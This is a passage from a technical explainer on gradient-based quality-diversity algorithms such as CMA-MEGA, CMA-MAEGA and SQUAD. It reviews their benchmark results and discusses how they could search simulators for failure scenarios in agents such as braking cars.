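η × (average step) / √(average squared step),

with a correction for the first few iterations, when the averages contain little history. In the 2021 experiments, the running average of the steps kept 90% of its old value in each iteration, and that of the squares kept 99.9%.

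Adam scales each parameter's step separately, so small consistent steps move a parameter further than large ones that cancel out. With η = 0.002, a parameter whose step is always 1 and one whose step is always 0.01 both move by 0.002 per iteration. If a parameter's step alternates between +1 and −1, the average step stays near zero and the parameter moves by only about 0.0001 per iteration.

The branches still come from weighted sums of the normalized gradients, and CMA-ES still adapts the weights. But because Adam rescales each parameter separately, θ can now move outside the low-dimensional space that the gradients span.

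### The 2021 benchmarks

The 2021 study compared these algorithms on linear projection, the robot arm and an image generator. Linear projection is the task with two sums of 500 parameters, in its sphere and Rastrigin versions. None of these benchmarks tests an agent for failures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose them because they could compute exact gradients of every objective and measure.

Each algorithm ran for 10,000 iterations, with 20 trials on linear projection and on the arm. Both tasks had 1,000 parameters and an archive of 100 by 100 cells. The study compares the algorithms by iteration, not by running time, although the amount of computation per iteration differs between them. CMA-ME uses no gradients, CMA-MEGA uses them at one scenario per iteration, and OMG-MEGA uses them at every scenario it branches from.

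The table shows the mean QD-scores. OG-MAP-Elites (line) is the stronger of the two algorithms that use only the objective's gradient. It works like OG-MAP-Elites, but its random changes also shift a solution along the line joining two members of the archive.

| Benchmark | CMA-MEGA | OMG-MEGA | CMA-ME | OG-MAP-Elites (line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 75.29 | 71.58 | 1.08 | 15.01 |
| Rastrigin | 62.54 | 55.90 | 1.21 | 6.10 |
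| Arm | 74.18 | 44.12 | 55.98 | 59.66 |

CMA-MEGA filled every cell on both versions of linear projection. Its sphere score could not reach 100 because most cells cannot hold a perfect solution. For given values of the two sums, the best solution has equal parameters within each half. The benchmark's formulas imply that a full archive of such solutions would score about 75.4. CMA-MEGA came within about 0.1 of that, so a better algorithm could hardly score higher on this benchmark.

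The arm's tip can reach only a disc within the square archive, which limits coverage to about 78.5%. CMA-MEGA covered 74.18%, and its QD-score was also 74.18, so practically every solution it kept was perfect.

Most of the gain on linear projection came from the measure gradients. MAP-Elites (line), the derivative-free version of the line method, scored 12.21 on the sphere, and adding the objective's gradient raised this by less than 3 points. On Rastrigin, adding it lowered the score from 8.12 to 6.10. OMG-MEGA, which uses the measure gradients as well, scored above 50 on both.

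On the arm, by contrast, CMA-ME beat OMG-MEGA, even though CMA-ME uses no gradients and OMG-MEGA uses all of them. CMA-ME adapts its steps, while OMG-MEGA keeps the spread of its coefficients fixed. Fontaine and Nikolaidis concluded that adapting the coefficients is critical for the best performance. Their comparison supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because CMA-MEGA also moves one scenario over many iterations, restarts, and allows negative weights on the objective. The starting value of σ_g on the arm differed too, at 0.05 for CMA-MEGA and 1.0 for OMG-MEGA.

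Adam made little difference on these benchmarks, which the researchers attributed to the regular shape of both problems. With Adam, CMA-MEGA scored 75.30 on the sphere and 73.82 on the arm. The small step size may also explain the sphere result. With η = 0.002, Adam can shift a sum of 500 parameters by only about 1 unit per iteration, while a cell is 51 units wide. In 10,000 iterations, θ could have passed through a few hundred of the 10,000 cells at most, so the branches must have filled nearly all of them.

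### How much depends on the setup?

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also ran the derivative-free algorithms for a million iterations, 100 times as many as CMA-MEGA, to test whether more simulations could make up for the missing gradients. On the sphere, CMA-ME rose to 5.30 and MAP-Elites (line) to 34.74. On the arm, they reached 61.45 and 61.59. All four scores are still below CMA-MEGA's on the same problems after 10,000 iterations. The time spent computing three gradients per iteration therefore can't explain the gap on these two problems, unless the gradients take many times as long as the simulations they accompany.

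The coarse archive put CMA-ME at a disadvantage. When cells are large, a batch often leaves the archive unchanged, which makes CMA-ME restart. Each restart discards the shape its Gaussian has acquired, so the algorithm behaves much like MAP-Elites. With a finer archive of 500 by 500 cells, CMA-ME scored 6.82 on the sphere, against 4.96 for MAP-Elites (line) and 2.37 for MAP-Elites, but it still filled less than 8% of the archive.

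The number of parameters probably matters more. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022) repeated the benchmarks in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* with 100 parameters instead of 1,000. The table compares the 2022 QD-scores with those from 2021.

| Algorithm | Sphere, 1,000 parameters | Sphere, 100 parameters | Arm, 1,000 parameters | Arm, 100 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA | 75.29 | 75.32 | 74.18 | 75.21 |
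| CMA-ME | 1.08 | 36.50 | 55.98 | 75.82 |
| MAP-Elites | 1.04 | 41.64 | 1.97 | 71.40 |

With 100 parameters, CMA-ME did as well as CMA-MEGA on the arm, and even MAP-Elites came close. On the sphere, CMA-MEGA's lead shrank from about seventyfold to about twofold. The later experiments also ran 15 searches in parallel with a shared archive and changed CMA-ME's restart rule, so the smaller number of parameters does not explain the whole difference.

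Results on the smaller problems are the better guide for scenario testing, because the joystick experiment had nine parameters and many scenarios have only a few dozen. The large gains of 2021 are most relevant to scenarios that need hundreds of parameters, for example to describe every vehicle's full path, and even then only if the gradients are as reliable as in these benchmarks.

### The image generator reverses the order

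The third benchmark replaces formulas with neural networks. *StyleGAN* turns a list of 512 numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a face. *CLIP* scores how well a picture matches a line of text. Since both are neural networks, automatic differentiation can compute how the CLIP score changes with each number in the latent code.

The objective was how well a picture matched "Elon Musk with short hair." The measures were how well it matched "A person with red hair." and "A man with blue eyes.", so the search was for pictures of one man with varied hair and eye color. Each algorithm had five trials of 10,000 iterations and an archive of 200 by 200 cells. The experiment left out OMG-MEGA and the algorithms that use only the objective's gradient, because calculating gradients for every candidate would have taken too much computation.

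| Algorithm | QD-score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA (Adam) | 21.82 | 30.73% |
| CMA-ME | 18.96 | 26.18% |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 16.54 | 25.73% |
| MAP-Elites | 13.88 | 23.15% |
| CMA-MEGA | 5.36 | 8.61% |

CMA-MEGA with Adam came first, but plain CMA-MEGA, the best or nearly the best algorithm on the other benchmarks, came last. Even MAP-Elites, which changes the latent code at random, scored more than twice as high as plain CMA-MEGA.

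Two more sets of trials, with prompts for Beyoncé and Jennifer Lopez and with hair and age as the intended measures, gave the same result. In both, plain CMA-MEGA scored lowest, at 3.37 and 3.14, and the Adam variant scored highest, at 16.08 and 17.06. Across the three people, the Adam variant scored between 11% and 15% higher than the best derivative-free algorithm, a far smaller lead than on the sphere, where it scored about six times as high.

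### Steep in some directions, flat in others

Fontaine and Nikolaidis conjectured that plain CMA-MEGA failed because of the *conditioning* of the mapping from latent code to CLIP score. A function is ill-conditioned if it curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. For example, the function −(x² + 100y²) has its maximum at (0, 0) and its gradient is (−2x, −200y). A step of 0.005 times the gradient brings y to 0 but reduces x by only 1%, so x needs about 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. Doubling the step size would make y jump back and forth across the peak without getting closer, and x would still fall by only 2% per step.

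CMA-ES handles such problems well when it searches the parameters directly, because it can stretch its Gaussian along x and narrow it along y. CMA-MEGA's Gaussian covers only the gradient coefficients, so it can scale a whole gradient but cannot change the ratio between that gradient's x and y components. Adam partly corrects this by adjusting each parameter's step, but it helps less when the steep direction runs diagonally across several parameters.

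Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore warned that OMG-MEGA and CMA-MEGA would have difficulty on highly ill-conditioned problems, where they expected CMA-ME to do better. In their 2022 follow-up, a newer derivative-free algorithm outscored even the Adam variant on StyleGAN, and they gave the same explanation.

The conjecture is plausible, but the 2021 study did not test it, and Adam changed the length of the steps as well as their direction. Plain CMA-MEGA normalized its gradients and started with σ_g = 0.002. If that value is a standard deviation, the algorithm's first steps were a few thousandths long in total. Adam could change each of the latent code's 512 numbers by 0.002, for a total step length of about 0.045. A fair test would give both versions steps of similar length, or vary only a problem's conditioning.

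A driving scenario can easily be ill-conditioned. A tenth of a second's difference in when a pedestrian steps into the road may change the outcome completely, while the speed of a car two lanes away hardly matters. Rescaling the parameters helps when each one's influence is known in advance, but not when that influence changes from one scenario to the next or when the outcome depends on a combination of parameters, such as the difference between two arrival times. For such a problem, the StyleGAN results are a reason to run the Adam variant and CMA-ME alongside plain CMA-MEGA before relying on any of them.

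### High scores for bad pictures

The image experiments also showed that a gradient search can exploit errors in the model that scores its results. For the Beyoncé prompt, only one of the five archives from the Adam variant was free of significant artifacts. In the other four trials, the search had moved far from the latent codes that StyleGAN was trained on. CLIP gave the distorted pictures high scores, so they replaced better pictures found earlier, and each replacement raised the QD-score.

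Small changes in settings similarly led CMA-MEGA and all the derivative-free algorithms too far from the center of the latent space, where the pictures became unrealistic. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest confining the search to a sphere of fixed radius around the center. The equivalent in scenario testing would be a limit on how far a scenario may depart from plausible traffic.

A measure can also mislead the search. CLIP does not measure age, so the researchers used the match with "A small child." as a stand-in. In the search for images of Jennifer Lopez, this produced an older face on a younger head. When they replaced this measure with "A frowning person.", the archive contained younger faces that the earlier search had missed. StyleGAN could generate those faces and CLIP could recognize them, but the gradient of the "small child" measure had not led the search to them.

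## What if failure scores are flat or the measures are many?

CMA-MEGA chooses its next step by how much each candidate improves the archive, but in some problems this signal misleads the search or disappears. Fontaine and Nikolaidis address three weaknesses of CMA-ME. CMA-MEGA ranks its candidates the same way, so it can have the same weaknesses.

CMA-ME tends to leave a region before it has finished improving the solutions there. Suppose a cell's occupant scores 0.3 and the search finds a replacement scoring 99. The improvement is 98.7, so the search moves toward that solution. If it then finds one scoring 100 in the same cell, the improvement is only 1, and the search will probably move elsewhere, even though this is its best solution so far. In failure search, such a small gain may turn a near miss into a collision.

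The signal disappears when many scenarios have the same score. Every timeout in the joystick experiment scored 10 s, and a tester who records only whether the car crashed has just two scores. The search then gets a reward only when it fills an empty cell. Batches that land in filled cells change nothing, so the search keeps restarting.

Large cells also limited CMA-ME's performance in the 2021 experiments, and later tests with 25 archive sizes confirmed this. With large cells, the ranking changes faster than CMA-ES can adapt. MAP-Elites did worse with smaller cells because it had more occupants to vary at random.

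### A threshold that rises gradually

CMA-MAEGA, short for Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing via a Gradient Arborescence, tackles these weaknesses by changing what counts as an improvement. It takes the same kind of step as CMA-MEGA but gives each cell an *acceptance threshold* t, which starts at a minimum score, min_f, that the user sets. A new scenario with score f earns an improvement of f − t. If this is positive, the scenario enters the cell, and the threshold moves part of the way toward its score:

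t ← (1 − α)t + αf.

The *archive learning rate* α lies between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens when α is 0.5, the threshold starts at 0, and five scenarios in a row, each with a score of 100, land in the same cell.

| Scenario | Threshold before it arrives | Improvement in CMA-MAEGA | Improvement in CMA-MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
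| 5 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 0 |

Once CMA-MEGA has found a scenario in a cell, it gives no credit for later scenarios there unless they score higher. CMA-MAEGA reduces the credit gradually, which gives the search time to look for worse failures nearby.

A cell's threshold can be lower than the best score found there. If the third scenario had scored 80, it would have exceeded the threshold of 75 and replaced a scenario that scored 100. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore also kept the best solution from each cell, and a tester would need to do the same.

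The thresholds also change the order of the four branches in the braking example. Suppose the near miss and the older collision are each the only scenario its cell has received. With α = 0.5 and min_f = 0, each cell's threshold is half its scenario's score.

| Coefficients (f, headway, stopping distance) | Score | Threshold | Improvement | Rank in CMA-MAEGA | Rank in CMA-MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
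| (1, 1, 0) | 9.69 | 0 | 9.69 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 14.28 | 5.50 | 8.78 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 10.84 | 4.17 | 6.67 | 3 | 4 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | 2.60 | 0 | 2.60 | 4 | 2 |

The mild scenario, in which the cars stop 7.4 m apart, drops from second place to last. A scenario that opens a new cell no longer ranks first automatically, because it now gets credit only for its score. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two best branches, the average coefficients are now (1, 0.6, 0). θ moves to a collision with a final gap of −0.60 m, whereas CMA-MEGA moved it to a near miss with a gap of 1.65 m. A tester who wants more exploration can lower min_f, which raises the improvement for an empty cell more than for a cell that already has scenarios.

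At α = 0, the thresholds never rise, so the search ranks branches by score alone. It uses the measure gradients only to find worse failures, and the ranking doesn't reward spreading out. At α = 1, each threshold equals the best score found in its cell, and CMA-MAEGA becomes CMA-MEGA, as long as min_f is low enough that new cells always rank first.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested different values of α only in CMA-MAE, the version without gradients. On the sphere benchmark with 100 parameters, its QD-score was 5.82 at α = 0 and 37.01 at α = 1. At 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, it stayed between 60 and 65, so the exact value matters little on this problem as long as α is not at either extreme.

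### When every scenario scores the same

Suppose every scenario has the same score C. After j visits to a cell, the improvement still available there is

C − t = (C − min_f)(1 − α)ʲ.

For timeouts of 10 s, with min_f = 0 and α = 0.5, a scenario's improvement is 10 in an empty cell, 5 in a cell with one earlier visit, and 2.5 in a cell with two. The improvement depends only on the number of visits, so scenarios in rarely visited cells rank highest. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this *density descent* because the search moves toward the parts of the archive where it has generated the fewest scenarios. CMA-ES uses only the ranking, which is the same for any α strictly between 0 and 1.

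Rounding limits this in practice. In double precision, the threshold becomes indistinguishable from C after about 50 visits at α = 0.5, but keeps rising for about 3,000 visits at α = 0.01.

The result also holds for the gradient version. On a constant objective, ∇f is zero, so each branch becomes

θ′ = θ + c₁∇m₁(θ) + … + c_k∇m_k(θ).

When the failure score is flat, the coefficient c₀ has no effect, as long as the code skips zero gradients. CMA-ES adapts the remaining coefficients toward steps that reach rarely visited cells. For example, in the joystick experiment, the search could use the gradient of the distance between the bottles to move toward distances it has rarely tried, even if every scenario there is a timeout. This works only if the measures have useful gradients. A measure such as the number of cars in the scene doesn't change under small steps, so its gradient is zero too.

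The proof assumes that the objective has the same value everywhere, but a failure score is more likely to be flat only in some regions. Fontaine and Nikolaidis conjecture that density descent also takes over wherever the thresholds have nearly reached the best possible scores, but they give only an informal argument for this.

In the *plateau* version of linear projection, which tests flat scores, every solution scores 100 as long as its parameters stay within their limits. CMA-MAE had a QD-score of 79.27, compared with 47.07 for MAP-Elites and 34.54 for CMA-ME. CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA, which use gradients, both reached the maximum of 100. The measure gradients were enough to fill the archive, so this benchmark can't show whether the thresholds help a gradient search when scores are flat.

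### Matching the threshold to the cell size

If a tester splits every cell into four, the same number of scenarios spreads over four times as many cells, and each threshold gets only a quarter of the updates. A larger α makes up for this. If the new archive has r times as many cells as the old one, the formula is

α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)ʳ.

When the archive grows from 100 by 100 cells to 200 by 200, an α of 0.01 becomes 0.0394. The formula comes from the expression for C − t above, so it assumes a constant objective and scenarios that spread evenly over the cells. With this correction, CMA-MAE's QD-score barely changed across the 25 archive sizes, even on benchmarks where the objective wasn't constant. The study did not repeat this test with CMA-MAEGA, which uses the same thresholds.

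### What the thresholds gained

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared CMA-MAEGA with CMA-MEGA over 10,000 iterations, with 20 trials on the first four benchmarks in the table and five trials on the image generators. The last column shows CMA-MAE, to separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the gradients.

| Benchmark | CMA-MEGA | CMA-MAEGA | CMA-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 75.32 | 75.39 | 64.86 |
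| Rastrigin | 63.07 | 63.06 | 52.65 |
| Plateau | 100.00 | 100.00 | 79.27 |
| Arm | 75.21 | 79.27 | 79.03 |
| StyleGAN | 16.08 | 16.20 | 17.67 |
| StyleGAN2 | 9.17 | 11.51 | Not run |

CMA-MAEGA did significantly better than CMA-MEGA on the sphere, the arm and StyleGAN2. The sphere result matters little in practice, because CMA-MEGA was already almost at the maximum. On the arm, CMA-MAEGA raised coverage from 75.25% to 79.35%, close to this grid's maximum of 80.24%. But CMA-MAE did almost as well there without gradients, so the gain on the arm came from the thresholds.

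StyleGAN2, a newer version of the face generator, is the most informative of these benchmarks. The search had to set 9,216 numbers for each picture instead of 512. A covariance matrix for that many parameters has about 85 million entries, so the researchers left out CMA-ME and CMA-MAE. MAP-Elites scored −936.96 because its random changes produced codes unlike those StyleGAN2 had learned from, and a penalty gave such codes negative scores. The same penalty kept the gradient searches near the learned codes, so they needed fewer restarts. Fontaine and Nikolaidis think this gave CMA-MAEGA more time to benefit from density descent. They also acknowledge that the benefit became clear only on this harder problem, since existing algorithms already solve many of the others almost perfectly.

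### Why cells fail with many measures

A grid with 10 intervals per measure has 100 cells for two measures, 10,000 for four and 10¹⁶ for sixteen. A *centroidal Voronoi tessellation* (CVT) keeps the number of cells fixed by spreading a chosen number of points over the measure space and assigning each scenario to the nearest one. But the cells become larger as the number of measures grows.

Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 1 and 10,000 equal cubes fill the space. Each side of a cube is 0.01 long with two measures, 0.1 with four, 0.32 with eight and 0.56 with sixteen. CVT cells are not cubes, but they also get wider as measures are added. With sixteen measures, a scenario may have to change one of them by more than half its range to leave its cell. Most branches therefore stay in occupied cells, and moving toward new behavior without reaching it does little to raise a branch's rank.

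Adding measures also increases the computation, because each measure needs its own gradient. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* gives this as one reason for leaving DQD algorithms out of its experiments. Its tasks with 784 measures also included a rendering step that has no derivatives.

### A score without cells

In December 2025, Saeed Hedayatian and Stefanos Nikolaidis proposed a QD score that needs no cells, in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*. They treat each scenario as a lamp that lights up the measure space around it. A worse failure shines more brightly, and the light fades with distance. At each point, only the brightest light counts. The *soft QD score* adds up this light over the whole measure space:

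S = ∫ maxᵢ [fᵢ exp(−‖s − m(θᵢ)‖² / (2σ²))] ds.

Here fᵢ is the score of scenario i, m(θᵢ) is its position in the measure space, and σ sets how far its influence extends in that space. Two severe failures give a higher S when they are far apart than when they are close together. Adding a scenario never lowers S, and neither does making a failure more severe without changing its measures. As σ approaches zero, S approaches, apart from a constant factor, the ordinary QD-score of an archive with cells small enough that each scenario has its own.

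The integral is hard to maximize directly because of the maximum inside it, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis derived a lower bound. The larger of two numbers equals their sum minus the smaller one. For a longer list, the exact formula subtracts the smaller number of every pair, adds back the smallest of every triple, and continues with larger groups. Stopping after the pairs gives a result that is never too high. The researchers then replace the smaller number x of each pair with the geometric mean √(xy), which is at least as large, so the result can only fall further. The remaining integrals have exact solutions. Apart from a constant factor, the bound is

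Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖m(θᵢ) − m(θⱼ)‖² / γ²),

where the second sum covers every pair of scenarios and γ² = 8σ².

The first sum rewards severe failures, and the second penalizes pairs with similar measures. For two scenarios with scores of 9 and 4, the bound is 13 − 6 = 7 if their measures are identical. It rises to 10.8 when the measures are a distance γ apart and to 12.9 at 2γ, so following the bound's gradient pushes the measures apart. Stein variational gradient descent, a method for approximating probability distributions, uses a similar repulsion between sample points.

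The bound is poor when scenarios are close together. If four scenarios have the same measures and the same score f, the true value is f, but the bound is 4f − 6f = −2f. Making all four failures milder would then raise the bound, so the search depends on the repulsion to separate them early. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis show that the error from leaving out the larger groups shrinks as the scenarios spread out.

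In the same formula, if all scenarios have the same positive score, the first sum is constant and the search only spreads them out. If the scores are all zero, the repulsion vanishes too. A tester who scores crashes 1 and everything else 0 would therefore get no signal from the scenarios without a crash, but can avoid this by giving them a small positive score.

### How SQUAD moves a population

SQUAD, short for Soft QD Using Approximated Diversity, maximizes this bound with gradients. It starts with a random population, usually of 1,024 solutions, and updates them in batches of 64. For each solution in a batch, it computes the repulsion from only the 16 nearest neighbors in the measure space. It then moves the batch one step with Adam and evaluates the solutions again.

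A population of 1,024 has 523,776 pairs, but with 16 neighbors each, SQUAD needs only 16,384 repulsion terms. Leaving out the more distant pairs has little effect because repulsion fades quickly with distance. On one benchmark, using 4, 8, 16 or 32 neighbors gave QD-scores between 5,020 and 5,370. With no neighbors, and so no repulsion, the score was 90.

The bound is a single number, so reverse-mode differentiation needs only one backward pass to calculate its gradient for a solution, however many measures there are. But SQUAD needs this pass for every solution in every iteration, whereas CMA-MEGA needs gradients only at its current scenario.

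The derivation assumes that measures can take any value, but most have limits. For a measure m that runs from 0 to 1, SQUAD therefore uses the *logit*, ln(m/(1 − m)), which can take any value. The logit also stretches distances near the limits, so the distance between 0.90 and 0.99 becomes about six times as large as that between 0.50 and 0.60. Without the logit, SQUAD's QD-score on the same benchmark fell from 5,090 to 2,960.

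SQUAD returns only the final population. If a scenario produces a collision and later updates change it, that collision is lost, so a tester should save every failure found during the search.

### Four, eight and sixteen measures

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis first tested SQUAD on the Rastrigin version of linear projection, with 1,024 parameters and ten runs per algorithm. They divided the parameters into 4, 8 or 16 groups and used the average of each group as a measure. CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA searched with an archive of 10,000 CVT cells. To compare the results, the researchers sorted each algorithm's solutions into a separate archive of 512 cells.

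They also calculated the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many clearly different kinds of solution a collection contains. The score is 1 if all solutions have the same measures, and it rises as the solutions become less alike.

| Measures | Algorithm | Mean score | Vendi score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | SQUAD | 68.36 | 6.55 | 86.4% |
| 4 | CMA-MAEGA | 66.02 | 6.93 | 98.7% |
| 4 | CMA-MEGA | 66.40 | 7.61 | 99.5% |
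| 8 | SQUAD | 69.41 | 9.17 | 93.1% |
| 8 | CMA-MAEGA | 62.12 | 9.27 | 100.0% |
| 8 | CMA-MEGA | 62.13 | 7.58 | 99.9% |
| 16 | SQUAD | 72.86 | 6.61 | 91.1% |
| 16 | CMA-MAEGA | 64.76 | 4.59 | 71.8% |
| 16 | CMA-MEGA | 58.11 | 3.73 | 99.8% |

CMA-MEGA found the most varied solutions with 4 measures, but SQUAD found better and more varied ones with 16. The evidence from the QD-score is weaker, because CMA-MAEGA's score did not differ significantly from the best algorithm's with either 8 or 16 measures. CMA-MAEGA's results with 16 measures varied widely from run to run.

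With sixteen measures, CMA-MEGA has 99.8% coverage but a low Vendi score. The cells are large and probably all reach close to the middle of the measure space, so a fairly tight group of solutions can fill nearly all of them. In that case, high coverage is weak evidence of variety. The Vendi score isn't neutral either, because it measures similarity with the same kind of formula that SQUAD uses for repulsion.

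Four other algorithms that did not use measure gradients had Vendi scores between 1.07 and 1.69 in all three versions. Two of them followed the gradient of the objective, but this did not help them find variety, which agrees with the 2021 results on linear projection.

### Paintings and faces

The study's other benchmarks used pictures. In image composition, a solution places 1,024 colored circles to resemble Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. Each circle has seven parameters, and the five measures describe the circles' sizes, colors and clustering. The StyleGAN2 benchmark used the prompt "A photo of Tom Cruise", with age and hair length as measures. A harder version asked for a detective from a noir film and had seven measures. The table gives QD-scores in thousands, summed over 1,024 cells for image composition and 512 for StyleGAN2.

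| Benchmark | SQUAD | CMA-MAEGA | CMA-MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image composition, 5 measures | 5.09 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| StyleGAN2, 2 measures | 13.41 | 6.82 | 8.70 |
| StyleGAN2, 7 measures | 2.55 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

SQUAD had the highest QD-score on all three. In image composition, it led because its solutions were better, with a mean score of 83.37 against 74.83 for CMA-MAEGA. Both methods filled only about 60 cells. On StyleGAN2, SQUAD led because its solutions were more varied. With two measures, its 256 pictures filled about 166 cells, while CMA-MEGA filled about 101. With seven measures, SQUAD filled about 31 cells and CMA-MEGA about 3.

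Part of SQUAD's lead on StyleGAN2 may come from tuning. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tuned the competing algorithms on linear projection and image composition, but mostly left them at their default settings on StyleGAN2. They set SQUAD's γ² to 0.01 for the version with two measures and 0.1 for the version with seven. This setting has a large effect, because a higher γ² makes the repulsion stronger and longer-range. Raising it from 0.001 to 50 in image composition made the pictures more varied but worse.

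The algorithms evaluated roughly the same number of solutions, but their running times differed greatly. In image composition, SQUAD ran for 190 minutes and the two archive algorithms for 8 minutes each. SQUAD overtook their final scores within 200 of its 1,000 iterations, or up to 38 minutes. On linear projection, where gradients take little compute, SQUAD finished in under a minute, while the other two took between 45 and 106 minutes. Reducing SQUAD's population from 1,024 solutions to 128 shortened image composition to 24 minutes but lowered the QD-score from 4.50 to 3.24 thousand in that test.

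### CMA-MEGA overtakes CMA-MAEGA

The StyleGAN2 results with two measures reverse the earlier order. CMA-MAEGA had beaten CMA-MEGA by 11.51 to 9.17 in the study that introduced it, but lost by 6.82 to 8.70 in the later one. The scores themselves are not comparable, because the earlier study divided them by the number of cells. The experiments also differed in other ways:

| | Earlier study | Later study |
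|---|---|---|
| Archive during the search | Grid of 40,000 cells | 40,000 CVT cells |
| Archive for the final score | The same grid | 512 CVT cells |
| Branches per iteration | 36 | 16 |
| Pictures evaluated per run | About 370,000 | About 45,000 |

The smaller budget is a plausible explanation. CMA-MAEGA stays longer in each promising region, which helps only if it has enough time left to explore the others. The coarser final archive may matter too, because filling small gaps between solutions doesn't count in it. Neither study varied these settings separately. Both ran each algorithm only five times, and in the later study the standard error of CMA-MAEGA's coverage was ten times that of CMA-MEGA's.

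CMA-MAEGA still outperformed CMA-MEGA in image composition, but on the harder StyleGAN2 task its lead was small compared with the variation between runs. So a tester has no good reason to assume the thresholds always help, especially with a small budget.

### One target for every kind of failure

*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the soft QD score but replaces the repulsion with targets. It places many target points in the measure space, for example 10,000, and treats each as a separate objective. A scenario does well on a target if it has a high score and its measures are close to that point. A much smaller set of scenarios must together cover all the targets.

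The simplest way to judge such a set is to add up the best value at each target. This sum approximates the soft QD score itself, whereas SQUAD maximizes a lower bound on it. Four identical scenarios count as one, so crowding doesn't make the total negative as it does in SQUAD. But a scenario that isn't the best at any target doesn't affect the sum, so it gets no gradient.

Lin and colleagues weight all targets equally and report performance competitive with the leading QD algorithms on several benchmarks. A tester could instead give more weight to headways that are common on real roads. Targets have the same problem as cells when there are many measures, since 10,000 points spread over a sixteen-dimensional space lie far apart.

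## When are a simulator's gradients good enough?

The benchmarks for CMA-MEGA and related algorithms provide exact derivatives because they consist of short formulas or neural networks. A simulator that tests an agent performs many more calculations to turn a scenario into a score, and some of them have no useful derivative.

The scenario parameters θ set the starting state, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. At every time step, simulated sensors turn the state into readings, the tested agent turns the readings into an action, and the physics model turns the state and the action into the next state. After the last step, the simulator calculates f and m from the recorded states. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of these calculations, so if one derivative is zero, the gradients of f and m omit every effect of θ that passes through that calculation.

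Automatic differentiation gives no warning when this happens. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Physics, Different Gradients* that it returns the derivative of whichever branch the program took at each if-statement. It can return the wrong derivative even for a smooth function. ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere and has a derivative of 1. But software commonly sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, and it then returns 0 as the derivative of the whole expression at x = 0.

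### Crash flags and smoothed scores

Suppose a tester scores 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else. In the braking example's near miss, the cars stop 1.67 m apart, and a very small change in the starting gap, speed or braking would not cause a crash. The score's gradient there is therefore zero, even though the final gap has a clearly nonzero gradient.

One remedy is to replace the flag with a smooth curve. The sigmoid score 1/(1 + e^(gap/w)) is close to 0 for a large final gap, 0.5 at contact and close to 1 for a severe collision. The width w sets how gradual the change is. At a width of 1 m, the near miss scores 0.16, and the score rises at a rate of about 0.13 per meter as the gap shrinks. At a width of 0.1 m, the rate is only about 0.0000006 per meter.

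Normalizing the gradient removes that difference. The sigmoid score depends on θ only through the final gap, so its gradient points in the direction that shrinks the gap fastest, whatever the width. Once the search divides the gradient by its length, both widths give the same step. This works only if the slope is large enough for the computer to represent. At a width of 0.01 m, the slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹, which single precision rounds to zero, so normalization can't recover the direction.

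The slope also vanishes for severe crashes. With a final gap of −4.33 m and a width w of 0.1 m, the score differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁹. Double precision rounds this difference away, so a program that computes the slope as score × (1 − score)/w gets zero. The search then has no gradient to follow toward a worse crash.

Normalization amplifies errors as well. At a width of 0.1 m, the full gradient with respect to (g, v, a) has a length of about 0.000002. If rounding or an imprecise solver adds an error of length 0.00001, about five times the length of the correct gradient, the normalized step mostly follows the error. At a width of 1 m, the gradient has a length of 0.5 and the same error is negligible. A tester who can measure a distance should therefore use minus that distance as f, without the sigmoid.

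Simulators that stop at the first contact create another flat region. The final gap never falls below zero, so a light touch and a violent crash get the same score. The tester could score collisions by impact speed instead. In the braking example, if the lead car has already stopped, the impact speed is √(12x) m/s, where x is how many more meters the tested car needed to stop. The collision with a final gap of −4.33 m then has an impact speed of 7.2 m/s.

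This score's slope is 0.8 m/s per meter at that collision but 17 m/s per meter when x is 1 cm, and it grows without limit as the impact speed approaches zero. Shu and colleagues note that grazing contacts need separate treatment in simulators too. All near misses have an impact speed of zero, so the tester would still need to use the gap to compare them.

### A car that brakes by distance

The agent's decisions can produce a gradient with the wrong sign. In the braking example, the tested car reacts after a fixed 1 s. Suppose it instead starts braking when its sensor measures a gap of 26 m or less. The lead car brakes at 8 m/s², so the gap shrinks from 30 m by 4t² m in the first t seconds. It reaches 26 m after 1 s, so the tested car starts braking at the same time as before, and the result is the same near miss.

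But a longer initial gap now makes the final gap smaller. With an initial gap of 31 m instead of 30 m, the car starts braking after 1.12 s, and the final gap shrinks from 1.67 m to 0.31 m. Near the original scenario, each extra meter of initial gap reduces the final gap by about 1.5 m.

A simulator with time steps of 0.01 s checks the sensor once per step. For every initial gap from just over 29.92 m to 30.00 m, the car starts braking at 1.00 s. Within that range, each extra centimeter of initial gap adds a centimeter to the final gap. Just above 30.00 m, braking starts one step later, and the car travels another 0.2 m at full speed. The final gap therefore follows a sawtooth that rises with a slope of 1 and drops by 0.2 m about every 0.08 m, so its average slope is −1.5. Automatic differentiation returns 1, the slope of a single tooth. Shorter time steps make the teeth smaller but don't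 change their slope.

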